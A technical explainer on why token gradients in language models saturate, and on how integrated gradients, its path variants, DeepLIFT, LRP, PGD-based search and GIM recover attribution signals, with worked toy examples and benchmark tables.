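Direct measurements of saturation in the token gradients of recent language models are hard to find. Papers tend to cite saturation as a reason for choosing integrated gradients, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) does in its study of why language models overstate their confidence. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution scores to steer a model's output, compared plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients. It found integrated gradients the most reliable for both text models and models that also accept images. This result is consistent with widespread saturation, but integrated gradients also reduces noise by averaging gradients, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage comes from handling saturation better.

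The lack of measurements is a good reason to check each model and prompt separately. The checks below need at most a few dozen runs of the model.

### Raw scores and their sum

The first step is to print the scores before any software rounds, rescales or colours them. Many tools divide every score by the largest one. This is harmless if only the softmax is flat, but it would be misleading in the "than" example. "Claimed" would get 1.00, "shareholders" −0.39 and "more" −0.17, and the heatmap would look as vivid as one for an unsaturated gradient. Exponentiating turns near-zero scores into a column of 1.000s, which a reader may mistake for high scores. Hao's heatmaps show zeros where every value lies within 0.00001 of zero, so a printed zero may be a small nonzero number.

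Printing the gradient norm next to gradient × input helps to recognise saturation. If a token has a large norm but a dot product near zero, the terms in the dot product have cancelled out, and the target score is not flat around that token. If both values are tiny for every token, saturation is more likely.

What counts as tiny depends on the target score, so the next step is to compare the sum of the gradient × input scores with the change in the output. Gradient × input implicitly uses all-zero embeddings as its baseline. Running the model once with zero embeddings and subtracting the result from the original output gives the change that the scores ought to account for. For the toy classifiers:

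| Model and target score | Sum of scores | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, probability | 0.0073 | 0.730 |
| Additive, log-odds | 8 | 8 |
| Either-word, probability | 0 | 0.730 |
| Either-word, log-odds | 0 | 8 |

If the sum of the attributions is far too small for the probability but about right for the log-odds, the softmax is causing the saturation. If the sum is far too small for both, the layers before the softmax are probably saturated too.

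A mismatch can also have other causes. Suppose a model starts at z = −7 and one word adds 7 to z, so that p rises from 0.0009 to 0.5. The probability curve is steepest there, and the word's score is 7 × 0.25 = 1.75, more than three times the actual rise of 0.499. A sum that is too large therefore indicates that the function is curved, but not that it is flat at this input. Even when the sum matches, individual scores can be wrong, because a score that is too high for one token can offset one that is too low for another. The comparison is also useless if the model gives nearly the same output for zero embeddings as for the real text, since there is almost no change to explain.

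For a baseline other than zero, the gradient has to be multiplied by the embedding minus its baseline. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to score the internal components of language models, with a second prompt as the baseline. Gradient norms can't be checked this way because they are not shares of the output.

### The output along a scaling path

The clearest evidence of saturation comes from repeating the scaling experiment of *Gradients of Counterfactuals* on the text in question. The user multiplies all the token embeddings by α, runs the model for a series of values from 0 to 1, and plots both the probability and the log-odds. The table shows what this gives for the toy classifiers:

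| α | Additive: p | Additive: log-odds | Either-word: p | Either-word: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | −1 | 0.269 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.953 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.953 | 3 | 0.9991 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 0.993 | 5 | 0.9991 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.9991 | 7 | 0.9991 | 7 |

Both probability curves level off, so the two models would look alike in a plot of p alone. In the additive model, the log-odds keep rising by 2 points per row to the end, so explaining the log-odds instead of the probability is enough to fix the problem. In the either-word model, the log-odds stop rising at α = 0.5, where the combined presence of the two words reaches the cap. Any method that relies only on the gradient at the input will then miss both words, so the user needs a method that also examines inputs further away.

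If the curve is instead flat from beginning to end, the model gives the same answer with or without the information in the embeddings, perhaps because it is strongly biased towards one class whatever the text. Near-zero scores may then be correct for this baseline.

Evenly spaced values of α can miss a sudden rise. In a network like Hao's bracket predictor, where the units saturate almost immediately, the output may rise almost entirely just above α = 0, so values such as 0.001 and 0.01 are worth adding. The curve can also jump in a mixture-of-experts model. Because the scaled embeddings don't correspond to real words, a dip or bump in the middle may reflect how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. The stretch near α = 1 matters most for detecting saturation, and the embeddings there are close to the real ones.

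The curve describes all the tokens together, so other words can keep it rising steadily even when the gradient misses a pair of interchangeable words. If a word has a suspiciously low score, the user can scale it down alone and then together with words of similar meaning. In the either-word model, scaling down "superb" lowers the output only if "moving" is scaled down too.

### Numerical precision

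A score of exactly zero can be a rounding error. The bfloat16 format rounds 0.9991 to 1, so software using it computes p(1 − p) as 1 × 0. In the additive model, "superb" then gets a score of 0 instead of 0.0036. Even in the more precise 32-bit format, p rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17. A more precise format therefore helps only up to a point, unless the software also computes the log-odds from the logits.

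Low precision can also make gradients wrong without making them small. In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, Lee (2026) compared bfloat16 and 32-bit gradients in Gemma-4, a family of open models from Google. Most were gradients with respect to the small matrices that LoRA, a fine-tuning method, adds to each layer. Lee measured how closely the bfloat16 and 32-bit gradients agreed using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

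On long prompts, the two versions agreed almost perfectly (0.96 or above) in the upper third of the layers but were nearly unrelated in the lower third. In the lowest 12 layers of the 12-billion-parameter model, median agreement fell as texts got longer, from about 0.7 at 200 to 350 tokens to 0.48 at about 730 tokens and −0.13 at about 2,260. Qwen3.8-27B was much less affected.

Lee did not compute token attributions. But a gradient must pass back through all the lower layers to reach the embeddings, so bfloat16 attributions for long prompts in these Gemma models are doubtful. A user can check this by computing the scores in both formats and comparing the token rankings.

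If the 32-bit scores disagree with the lower-precision ones, the 32-bit scores are more accurate but may still be of little use. Lee multiplied the values in each layer by random factors very close to 1 and computed the 32-bit gradient again. Changes of about one part in a million made no difference. Changes of about one part in ten thousand left long-text gradients largely intact, with similarities of 0.91 to 0.99, but with image prompts the similarity fell below 0.9 in seven of ten measurements. A gradient that changes direction so easily describes the model only in a tiny region around the input, even if it is calculated correctly.

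These gradients were also far from flat. On image prompts, a vector passed back from layer 21 to layer 11 became 11 to 206 times longer. In the prompt with the largest gradient, one dark patch near the edge of a medical scan accounted for 54% of the squared gradient norm at layer 11, although the task was to locate a lesion elsewhere in the image.

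## Integrated gradients step by step

When a model's output rises early on the scaling path and then levels off, the gradient at the full input doesn't reflect the rise. Integrated gradients (IG) accounts for it by averaging the gradients at many points between a baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-input network, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. F rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise.

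### The formula and the total

For a target score F, an input x and a baseline x′, the IG score of the i-th input number is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average slope along a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1).

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. To see why, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all i of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating the slope of g from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the sum term by term gives the IG scores, so their total equals this difference.

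The proof holds if F has kinks, but not if it has jumps. A jump changes the output without appearing in any gradient, which is why Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model had large discrepancies even with 200 points on the path.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not each feature's share. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrating gradients along any smooth path from the baseline to the input also gives scores that add up to F(x) − F(x′), and that different paths can give different scores. They chose the straight line because it is the only path that always preserves symmetry, meaning that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

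*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies IG to the internal layers of models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. It describes the scores as an exact division of the causal effect of inserting the prompt. The total is a causal effect, since running the model with and without the prompt measures it. But each token's share also depends on the path, so no such measurement can confirm it.

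*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) criticises IG for giving zero scores when the model's output is flat along the whole path. Its example is a ReLU network whose output is 0 everywhere from the baseline to the input. The zeros are correct for that baseline, because there is no change in output to divide up. The user needs a different baseline, and a longer path or more steps would not help. If the output for a confident prediction is much higher than at the baseline, exact IG scores can't all be near zero.

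### The algorithm for text

Software can't compute the integral exactly for a large model, so it averages the gradients at m points instead:

1. Choose a target score and a baseline embedding for each token, such as a vector of zeros.
2. For each of m values of α between 0 and 1, move all the embeddings that fraction of the way from the baseline to their real values.
3. Run the model on each set of interpolated embeddings and compute the gradient of the target score.
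4. Average the m gradients, entry by entry.
5. Multiply each entry of the average by the difference between the token's real embedding and its baseline.
6. Add up the products for each token to get its score.
7. Compare the sum of all the token scores with F(x) − F(x′).

Suppose "superb" has the embedding (3, 4), its baseline is (0, 0) and its average gradient is (0.05, −0.02). The products are 0.15 and −0.08, which add up to a score of 0.07 for the word. In step 6, some programs take the length of the vector of products instead of the sum, which would give 0.17. That loses the sign, and the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

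Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that the method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations. Unlike with leave-one-out, this count doesn't grow with the number of words, although each computation takes longer for a longer text. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* points out that the software can process the points in batches, since no point depends on the result at another.

### The additive model worked by hand

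The additive model gives "superb, moving film" a probability of 0.9991 and the empty input 0.269, a difference of 0.730. With the empty input as the baseline, "superb" and "moving" both have presence α along the path, so z = −1 + 8α. The slope of p with respect to either word is 4·p(1 − p). Because the two slopes are equal at every point and the two scores must add up to 0.730, each word scores 0.365. "Film" scores zero. Gradient × input gave "superb" and "moving" 0.0036 each, about a hundredth as much.

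A computer that averages four points gets a different answer. It can divide the path into four equal stretches and take the gradient at the end of each (right endpoints) or in the middle (midpoints):

| Right endpoint α | Slope of p | Midpoint α | Slope of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.786 | 0.125 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.181 | 0.375 | 0.420 |
| 0.75 | 0.027 | 0.625 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.875 | 0.010 |
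| Average | 0.249 | Average | 0.375 |

With right endpoints, the two words together get 0.499 instead of 0.730, so almost a third of the change is missing. This happens because the curve is steep near the baseline, and right endpoints measure the slope at the end of each step, where the curve is already flatter. With midpoints the total is 0.750, only 3% too high. Twenty right endpoints raise each word's score to 0.345 and a hundred to 0.361, whereas twenty midpoints already give 0.365. Midpoints take no more computation, but the original formula in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* uses right endpoints, as do several of the experiments below.

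For the log-odds, a single point would be enough, because the slope is 4 everywhere on the path.

### Two different models with the same scores

In the either-word model, gradient × input and leave-one-out both gave "superb" and "moving" a score of zero, but IG gives both words positive scores. The slope of z with respect to each word is 8 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The average slope is 4, so each word scores 4 for the log-odds. For the probability, the total is again 0.730, and each word again scores 0.365.

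These are the same scores as in the additive model. IG credits the words where the other methods missed them, but it can't show whether the words contribute separately or whether either would be enough by itself. Both models rise from the same output at the baseline to the same output at the input, so completeness gives them the same total. Within each model, the two words have equal slopes at every point on the path, so they split that total equally, even though the output rises sooner in the either-word model. Using more steps can't distinguish the models either. With four right endpoints, each word would get only about 0.09 for the probability in the either-word model, compared with 0.249 in the additive model, but this difference is entirely numerical error.

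A user who needs to tell the two cases apart has to remove the words separately as well as together.

IG results can also need careful interpretation in the opposite case, where both inputs are necessary. Suppose F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first input is the smaller one along the whole path, so IG gives it all the credit. A method that averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

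### How many steps are enough

Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, measured the completeness error for BERT and the similar model RoBERTa on three text classification datasets. They define the error as the gap between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′), divided by the size of that difference. For each model and dataset pair, they took 100 texts and recorded the smallest number of steps that brought the error below 5%.

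For the large version of BERT on news articles, 100 steps were enough for more than 60 of the texts and 1,000 steps for 98. But more steps did not always reduce the error, which rose and fell sharply for some texts. Even with 5,000 steps, a few errors exceeded 700%. Relative error can be very large when F(x) − F(x′) is close to zero, which may explain some of these values.

According to Makino and colleagues, the fluctuation occurs because the gradient is close to zero on most of the path and changes sharply in a few narrow places. If the only large gradient lies near α = 0.15, ten evenly spaced steps at 0.1, 0.2 and so on will miss it. One text had its largest error at 270 steps and its smallest at 870, because only the finer grid sampled a large gradient. In their examples, the error was concentrated on a few tokens, so it can change which words seem important.

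They recommend setting the number of steps for each text separately, for instance by doubling it until the error settles. It makes sense to wait until the ranking settles too. If the error fluctuates, the first value below 5% may be due to chance, and errors of opposite sign in different tokens can cancel in the total.

A smaller completeness gap does not always make the explanation noticeably better. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) increased the number of steps from 50 to 250 for BERT on film reviews, which reduced the average gap from 0.304 to 0.055. But removing the 20% of words with the highest scores lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.352 with 250 steps, compared with 0.345 with 50. Completeness is therefore useful for detecting a faulty calculation, but a small gap is weak evidence that the words are ranked well.

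### Flat stretches of the path

Even with enough steps, much of a score can come from parts of the path where the output hardly changes. Miglani and colleagues measured this in three image classifiers, using 2,500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They explained the logit of the labelled class with an all-zero baseline and 200 steps.

For each image, they found the first α at which the logit had completed 90% of its total rise. They called the part of IG before this point Left IG and the part after it Right IG. The two add up to ordinary IG, and by completeness the Left IG scores sum to 90% of the rise and the Right IG scores to 10%. For Inception-v3, the split was at α = 0.28 on average, so the last 72% of the path produced 10% of the rise.

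Right IG was the larger part in all three networks, although one might expect it to matter little. The table compares the lengths of the two lists of scores and gives each list's cosine similarity to ordinary IG.

| Network | Length of Right IG / Left IG | Similarity of Left IG to IG | Similarity of Right IG to IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
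| VGG-19 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The flat stretch of the path can change the ranking of words because the output stays flat whenever the words' contributions cancel, even if their individual gradients aren't zero. Suppose two words score 0.6 and 0.1 on the rising stretch, and −0.5 and 0.5 on the flat stretch. The flat stretch adds nothing to the total, but the final scores are 0.1 and 0.6, so the ranking reverses.

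Miglani and colleagues propose using Left IG alone, which they call a form of Split IG. In a test that compares deleting the highest-ranked pixels with deleting the lowest-ranked ones, Left IG did better than ordinary IG on all three networks (0.284 against 0.249 for Inception-v3, where higher is better). It also changed less when they added a little noise to the images. The improvements are consistent but fairly small, and Miglani and colleagues did not test text models. On text, Left IG could cut the path too early. It cuts where the output first passes 90% of the rise, and that point could be on a brief spike, as might happen in the language model from *Gradients of Counterfactuals*.

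Explaining the probability instead of the logit reduces the problem for confident predictions, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks the gradients wherever p is close to 1 on the path. In the additive model, 94% of each word's score for p comes from the first half of the path, compared with 50% for the log-odds. The same factor makes gradient × input useless for a confident prediction, but in IG it reduces how much the flat part of the path contributes to the scores. This only works when p levels off near 0 or 1. If p levels off at 0.5, the factor is 0.25 and the flat part keeps a lot of weight.

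They advise plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path, and comparing IG with Left IG if the output levels off while the gradients remain large.

### Paths that stay closer to real text

An embedding halfway between "good" and a baseline usually doesn't match any word, so the model may respond to it in ways that have little to do with language. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that passes near real words. Starting from "good", the method picks a suitable word, called an anchor, from the nearest words in the vocabulary. It then adjusts the anchor's embedding so that every entry lies between the values for "good" and the baseline, and repeats the search from the anchor. To compute the score, it multiplies the gradients by the steps between successive points and adds up the results.

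They tested the method with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three datasets of film reviews, using a padding token as the baseline. The points on the new paths were closer to real words, and the method's scores were better than IG's for eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on the IMDB reviews.

Enguehard argues that because ordinary IG changes all the words at once, the sentences along the path may no longer mean anything like the original. His sequential IG changes one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. It moves the word along a straight line from the embedding of the "mask" token, which BERT learned to fill in during training, to the word's own embedding, then does the same for every other word.

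The third variant, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024), addresses a weakness of Sanyal and Ren's method, whose anchors can fall far from the straight line or cluster together. It first places evenly spaced points on the line, then moves each one to a nearby real word, with the same adjustment as before. It also changes the baseline from the padding token to the mask token.

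All three papers test their scores by removing the 20% of words that rank highest and measuring the average drop in the predicted class's probability. These are the results for BERT on SST-2, where a larger drop is better:

| Paper | Ordinary IG | Discretized IG | The paper's new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and Ren | 0.237 | – | 0.292 |
| Enguehard | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |
| Sinha Roy and Kundu | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.293 |

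Ordinary IG scored much higher in Enguehard's experiment because he used the mask token as its baseline. With that baseline, it beat discretized IG on this test for all nine combinations of model and dataset. Enguehard concludes that keeping the path close to real words may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

The same change casts doubt on the results for uniform discretized IG. Sinha Roy and Kundu's figures for ordinary IG on SST-2 are identical to Sanyal and Ren's, which used a padding baseline, so the comparison mixes the effects of the path and the baseline. Enguehard's ordinary IG with a mask baseline had higher figures than uniform discretized IG for both models and all three datasets that the two papers share. The experiments were separate, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the baseline accounts for much of the gain.

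Moving the points to real words also makes the integration less accurate, because the steps become large and uneven. Sinha Roy and Kundu report median completeness errors of 30% to 110% for discretized IG and 15% to 31% for their own version. Both ranges are well above the 5% that Makino and colleagues aimed for.

Sequential IG has the best results, outperforming ordinary IG with the same baseline on seven of the nine combinations. In sequential IG, completeness holds for each word separately, so a word's score is the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. Enguehard then divides all the scores by the same number, which doesn't affect the ranking. Apart from numerical error, sequential IG is therefore leave-one-out with a mask token.

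Leave-one-out needs only one extra run per word, while sequential IG needs 10 to 50 gradient computations per word and took about five days on one graphics card for 2,000 IMDB reviews. More importantly for confident predictions, sequential IG brings back the weakness that ordinary IG fixed. If masking a word sets its presence to zero, both words in the either-word model score zero again. Sequential IG's good test results may partly reflect the test's similarity to the method, since both measure what happens when words are removed. Enguehard did not compare sequential IG with leave-one-out, which would have shown whether the gradients add anything.

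### The start of the path in language models

Most models that write text from left to right have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* considers having one an advantage of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens at every position. It claims that a path from the mask embedding to a real word passes through states the model encountered in training. This is true of the two ends, but training replaces whole tokens, so the model did not encounter blends of half mask and half word.

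In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) argue that the unfamiliar part of the path dominates the scores for ordinary language models. They gave LLaMA-3.2, a small open model from Meta, a sentence about a person's background and explained the logit of "liberal". The gradient norm at the input was highest for "Columbia", which they regard as the decisive word. IG with an all-zero baseline gave much more weight to the first few tokens.

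Liu and colleagues then examined the gradients along the path. Close to the baseline, at α ≈ 0.01, the gradients were large and fell off roughly exponentially from the first token onwards, whatever the words were. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of many transformers to direct a lot of attention to the earliest tokens regardless of content. At intermediate values of α, function words such as "and" often ranked highest.

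This detailed look at one sentence shows that the start of the path can behave strangely, but not how often this spoils the scores. Liu and colleagues score each token by the length of its vector of products rather than by the sum of those products. Large positive and negative entries that would cancel in ordinary IG therefore count in full, which may exaggerate the effect of the early tokens. They prefer "Columbia" because it makes sense to a reader, which is evidence of plausibility.

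Their larger experiment uses six models and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens, first with zeros and then with padding embeddings, and measured the average drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the results for LAMBADA, a dataset of story passages where the last word depends on the wider context. Higher values are better. Gradient × input again uses lengths instead of sums.

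| Model | IG, zeros | Gradient × input, zeros | IG, padding | Gradient × input, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

IG is clearly worse for the LLaMA models and about level for Qwen. For Gemma, it is worse with zeros but level with padding. On the other dataset, which contains German talks translated into English, IG was the best of all the methods for the larger Gemma model with zeros, but it lost this lead with padding. The claim that IG "performs poorly for LLMs" therefore overstates the results, which show that IG often does no better than a single gradient despite needing about 20 times the computation.

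The experiment provides less evidence about confident predictions because its averages include passages where the model wasn't confident in the correct token, and saturation gives IG an advantage mainly where the model is confident. The smallest value of α was 0.05, so the gradients at α ≈ 0.01 can't have directly caused the poor results.

*GrAInS* provides more favourable evidence from two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its target score is the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of an undesirable one, and it sums each token's products so that the scores keep their signs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, removing the tokens with the most negative scores made the models favour the preferred answer more, and removing those with the most positive scores made them favour it less. The signs of the scores therefore matched the effects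 of removal, although the software used only five steps. The contrast between two answers may have helped by cancelling part of the attention-sink effect.

Liu and colleagues distrust the start of the path and Miglani and colleagues distrust the end, but a user can't simply cut off both when explaining a confident prediction. The output usually makes most of its rise near the start, so Left IG keeps the stretch where the embeddings look least like real text. Leaving that stretch out would remove most of the change that the scores are supposed to explain. A user can check whether it matters by recomputing the scores without the points below α = 0.1. If the same words stay at the top, the strange gradients near the baseline did not determine the ranking. If the ranking changes, the explanation depends on how the model handles inputs that are barely text, and trying another baseline or removing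 the words directly would be a better guide.

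## Other ways to recover a gradient signal

Integrated gradients needs dozens of gradient computations along its path, many of them at inputs that barely resemble text. Several other methods avoid the path, either by changing the rules for passing gradients back through the network or by looking for usable gradients close to the input.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, compares the model's internal values at the input with those at a reference, such as all-zero embeddings. In the version that Yin and colleagues tested, the backward pass replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with a multiplier:

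multiplier = change in the unit's output / change in the unit's input

Both changes are measured from the reference. In the either-word model, the nonlinear unit is the min function, and its input is the sum of the two words' presences. Between the empty review and "superb, moving film", this sum rises from 0 to 2 and the function's output rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, although the function's slope at 2 is 0. Each word's presence changes by 1 and the function's output has a weight of 8 in the log-odds, so each word scores 1 × 0.5 × 8 = 4. To explain the probability, DeepLIFT treats the last step, from the log-odds z to the probability p, in the same way. Since p rises by 0.730 while z rises by 8, the multiplier is 0.091 and each word scores 0.365.

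Integrated gradients (IG) gave the same scores as DeepLIFT, but DeepLIFT needs only two runs of the model and one backward pass. Yin and colleagues note that the two methods diverge when tokens interact by multiplication, as in attention. When they removed the top-ranked words in tests on BERT, DeepLIFT did barely better than gradient × input.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back shares of the output instead of slopes. It starts with the logit of the chosen class. Each unit then divides its score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

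score passed from unit j to unit i = score of j × (weight × value of i) / total input of j

In the either-word model, z = 7 is the sum of 8 points from the min function and −1 from the starting score. The rule splits the 8 points between "superb" and "moving" in proportion to their contributions to the min function's input. Each word contributes 1 out of 2, so each scores 4. Because the rule doesn't use slopes, a flat unit doesn't block the score.

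This helped with Hao's bracket network, where gradient × input and IG gave only zeros. LRP gave the strongest score to the bracket that determined the answer and weaker scores to other open brackets. It did less well on the network that looks for subsequences such as "ab". In "acb", LRP gave the "a" a score of zero, although the string would not qualify without it. Hao explains that the counters used to compute the logit increase only when the network reads the second letter of a subsequence.

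LRP has its own problem with saturation. Hao demonstrated it on the network that decides whether a string has more a's than b's. This network keeps a counter in its memory that goes up for each "a" and down by the same amount for each "b". Gates with values between 0 and 1 control how much of the memory the network keeps and how much it adds. Each gate equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so it approaches 1 as m rises. If the gates are exactly 1, the counter is exactly 0 after equal numbers of a's and b's. A zero contributes nothing to the next step, so LRP passes no score back to earlier letters. If the gates are slightly below 1, the network loses a little of its memory at each step, and the counter doesn't return to exactly 0.

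Hao generated 1,000 strings that each contained such a balanced prefix, and counted how often LRP gave the prefix a blank heatmap:

| m | Average memory value after the prefix | Network's accuracy | Blank prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | −0.0013 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | −0.00018 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | −0.000025 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | −0.0000033 | 100% | 99.8% |

The network with almost no blank prefixes gets one string in ten wrong, so loosening the gates to fix the blanks can reduce accuracy. The blanks probably also depend on the constant 0.001 that Hao's version of LRP adds to the size of each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Without this constant, a tiny memory value c would shrink the prefix's total score, but each letter's share of that total would grow by the same factor, so c would cancel out. With the constant, a factor of about |c|/(|c| + 0.001)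 remains, which is 0.90 at m = 4 and 0.003 at m = 12. A smaller constant should therefore postpone the problem, but the scores can't be recovered if c is exactly zero.

### Searching near the input

Yin and colleagues borrow a technique from adversarial attacks, which look for small changes to an input that mislead a model. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves all the token embeddings in small steps that lower the model's confidence:

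new embeddings = P(old embeddings − α × gradient of the confidence at the old embeddings)

Here α sets the step size. The function P keeps the search local by pulling the embeddings back to a set distance from their original values whenever they move further than that. After 50 steps, VaPGD scores each token by how far its embedding has moved. PGDInp instead subtracts the final embedding from the original one and takes the dot product of the result with the original embedding. With a single step, VaPGD ranks tokens in the same order as the gradient norm, and PGDInp ranks them in the same order as gradient × input.

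The later steps use gradients at neighbouring points, which may be larger than the gradient at the input. In "A very funny movie.", the embedding of "funny" moved about twice as far as any other. But the search needs a nonzero gradient to start. In the either-word model, the gradient at "superb, moving film" is exactly zero, so the embeddings never move. A random nudge would help only if the search could go far enough, because both presences have to fall from 1 to 0.5, a distance of 0.71, before the output starts to drop. Yin and colleagues chose the maximum distance by trying four candidates on 50 examples.

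These scores take as much computation as IG with 50 points, and they don't add up to a change in the output. They also don't distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. In one sentence that BERT classified as positive, VaPGD ranked "hate" as important. Removing "hate" would hardly lower the model's confidence, but changing it to a more negative verb might reverse the prediction. VaPGD is therefore better for finding words where a small change could reverse the prediction than for finding words that support it.

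### How attention hides influential scores

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, trace some vanishing gradients to the attention layers of transformers. For each position, these layers compute an attention score for every position it can draw on. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors, which contain the information to copy.

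Suppose three tokens have attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, so the output is 0.997. If we block the first token, the softmax moves its weight to the second, which carries the same information, and the output falls only to 0.993. If we block both, it falls to 0. Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair. It works like the either-word model, with the softmax in place of the min function.

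The gradient misses both tokens' scores for the same reason. Let s_k be the weight of token k, and g_k the slope of the model's output with respect to that weight. Then

slope for attention score j = s_j × sum over the other tokens k of s_k × (g_j − g_k)

Raising one token's score takes weight away from the others, so the slope depends only on differences in g. In the example, the first two tokens have the same g, so the term comparing them is zero. The third token has a different g but hardly any weight, so the slope for the first score is only 0.498 × 0.003 × 1 = 0.0017.

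This affects only part of a token's influence, because a token also acts through its value. The slope of the output with respect to the first token's value is still 0.498. Self-repair hides what made the model attend to a token without necessarily hiding what the model copied from it.

To see how common self-repair is, Edin and colleagues examined the most influential 1% of attention weights in several language models. They counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. Blocking the two largest scores together also had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. However, the counts depend on the thresholds and don't measure how much self-repair distorts the final token scores.

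### Gradient Interaction Modifications

Edin and colleagues' remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's prediction alone and makes three changes to the backward pass.

The change aimed at self-repair is meant to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together. It recomputes each attention softmax at a higher temperature, which means first dividing the scores by a number above 1. With a temperature of 2, the weights in the example become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. The slope for the first score is then six times as large if the software also divides the slope by the temperature, and eleven times as large if it doesn't.

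GIM's next change concerns layer normalisation, which rescales a vector inside the network to a standard size. If one component of the vector shrinks, the rescaling enlarges the rest, which partly hides the reduction. GIM therefore treats the scaling factor as a constant when computing the gradient. For example, a simplified version of layer normalisation divides (3, 4) by its length, 5, and outputs the first entry, 0.6. The true gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and its dot product with (3, 4) is zero because making the whole vector longer doesn't change the output. With the divisor fixed at 5, the gradient is (0.2, 0) and the dot product is 0.6, the entire output.

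This may also explain why gradient × input did so much worse for BERT than for the BiLSTM in Yin and colleagues' tests. BERT adds position information to each word's embedding and normalises the result before its first layer, so scaling up the embedding has little effect. Their BiLSTM has no such normalisation. If this is the cause, BERT's gradients should be nearly at right angles to its embeddings even for uncertain predictions.

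The last change corrects double counting where the model multiplies two numbers that depend on the same input. In Edin and colleagues' example, an input of 3 produces 12 and 15, whose product is 180. Gradient × input credits the input once through each factor, for a total of 360. GIM halves the gradient at such products, which occur in three places in each layer. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than to the other.

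GIM then multiplies the modified gradient by the difference between each token's embedding and that of a whitespace token. Edin and colleagues tested it on seven language models and six datasets. The table gives comprehensiveness scores for film reviews. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's support for its prediction falls when the top-ranked tokens are removed, so higher is better. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, also halves the gradient at products. Edin and colleagues had no implementation of it for Gemma.

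| Model | Gradient × input | IG | DeepLIFT | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.44 | – | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.22 | – | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
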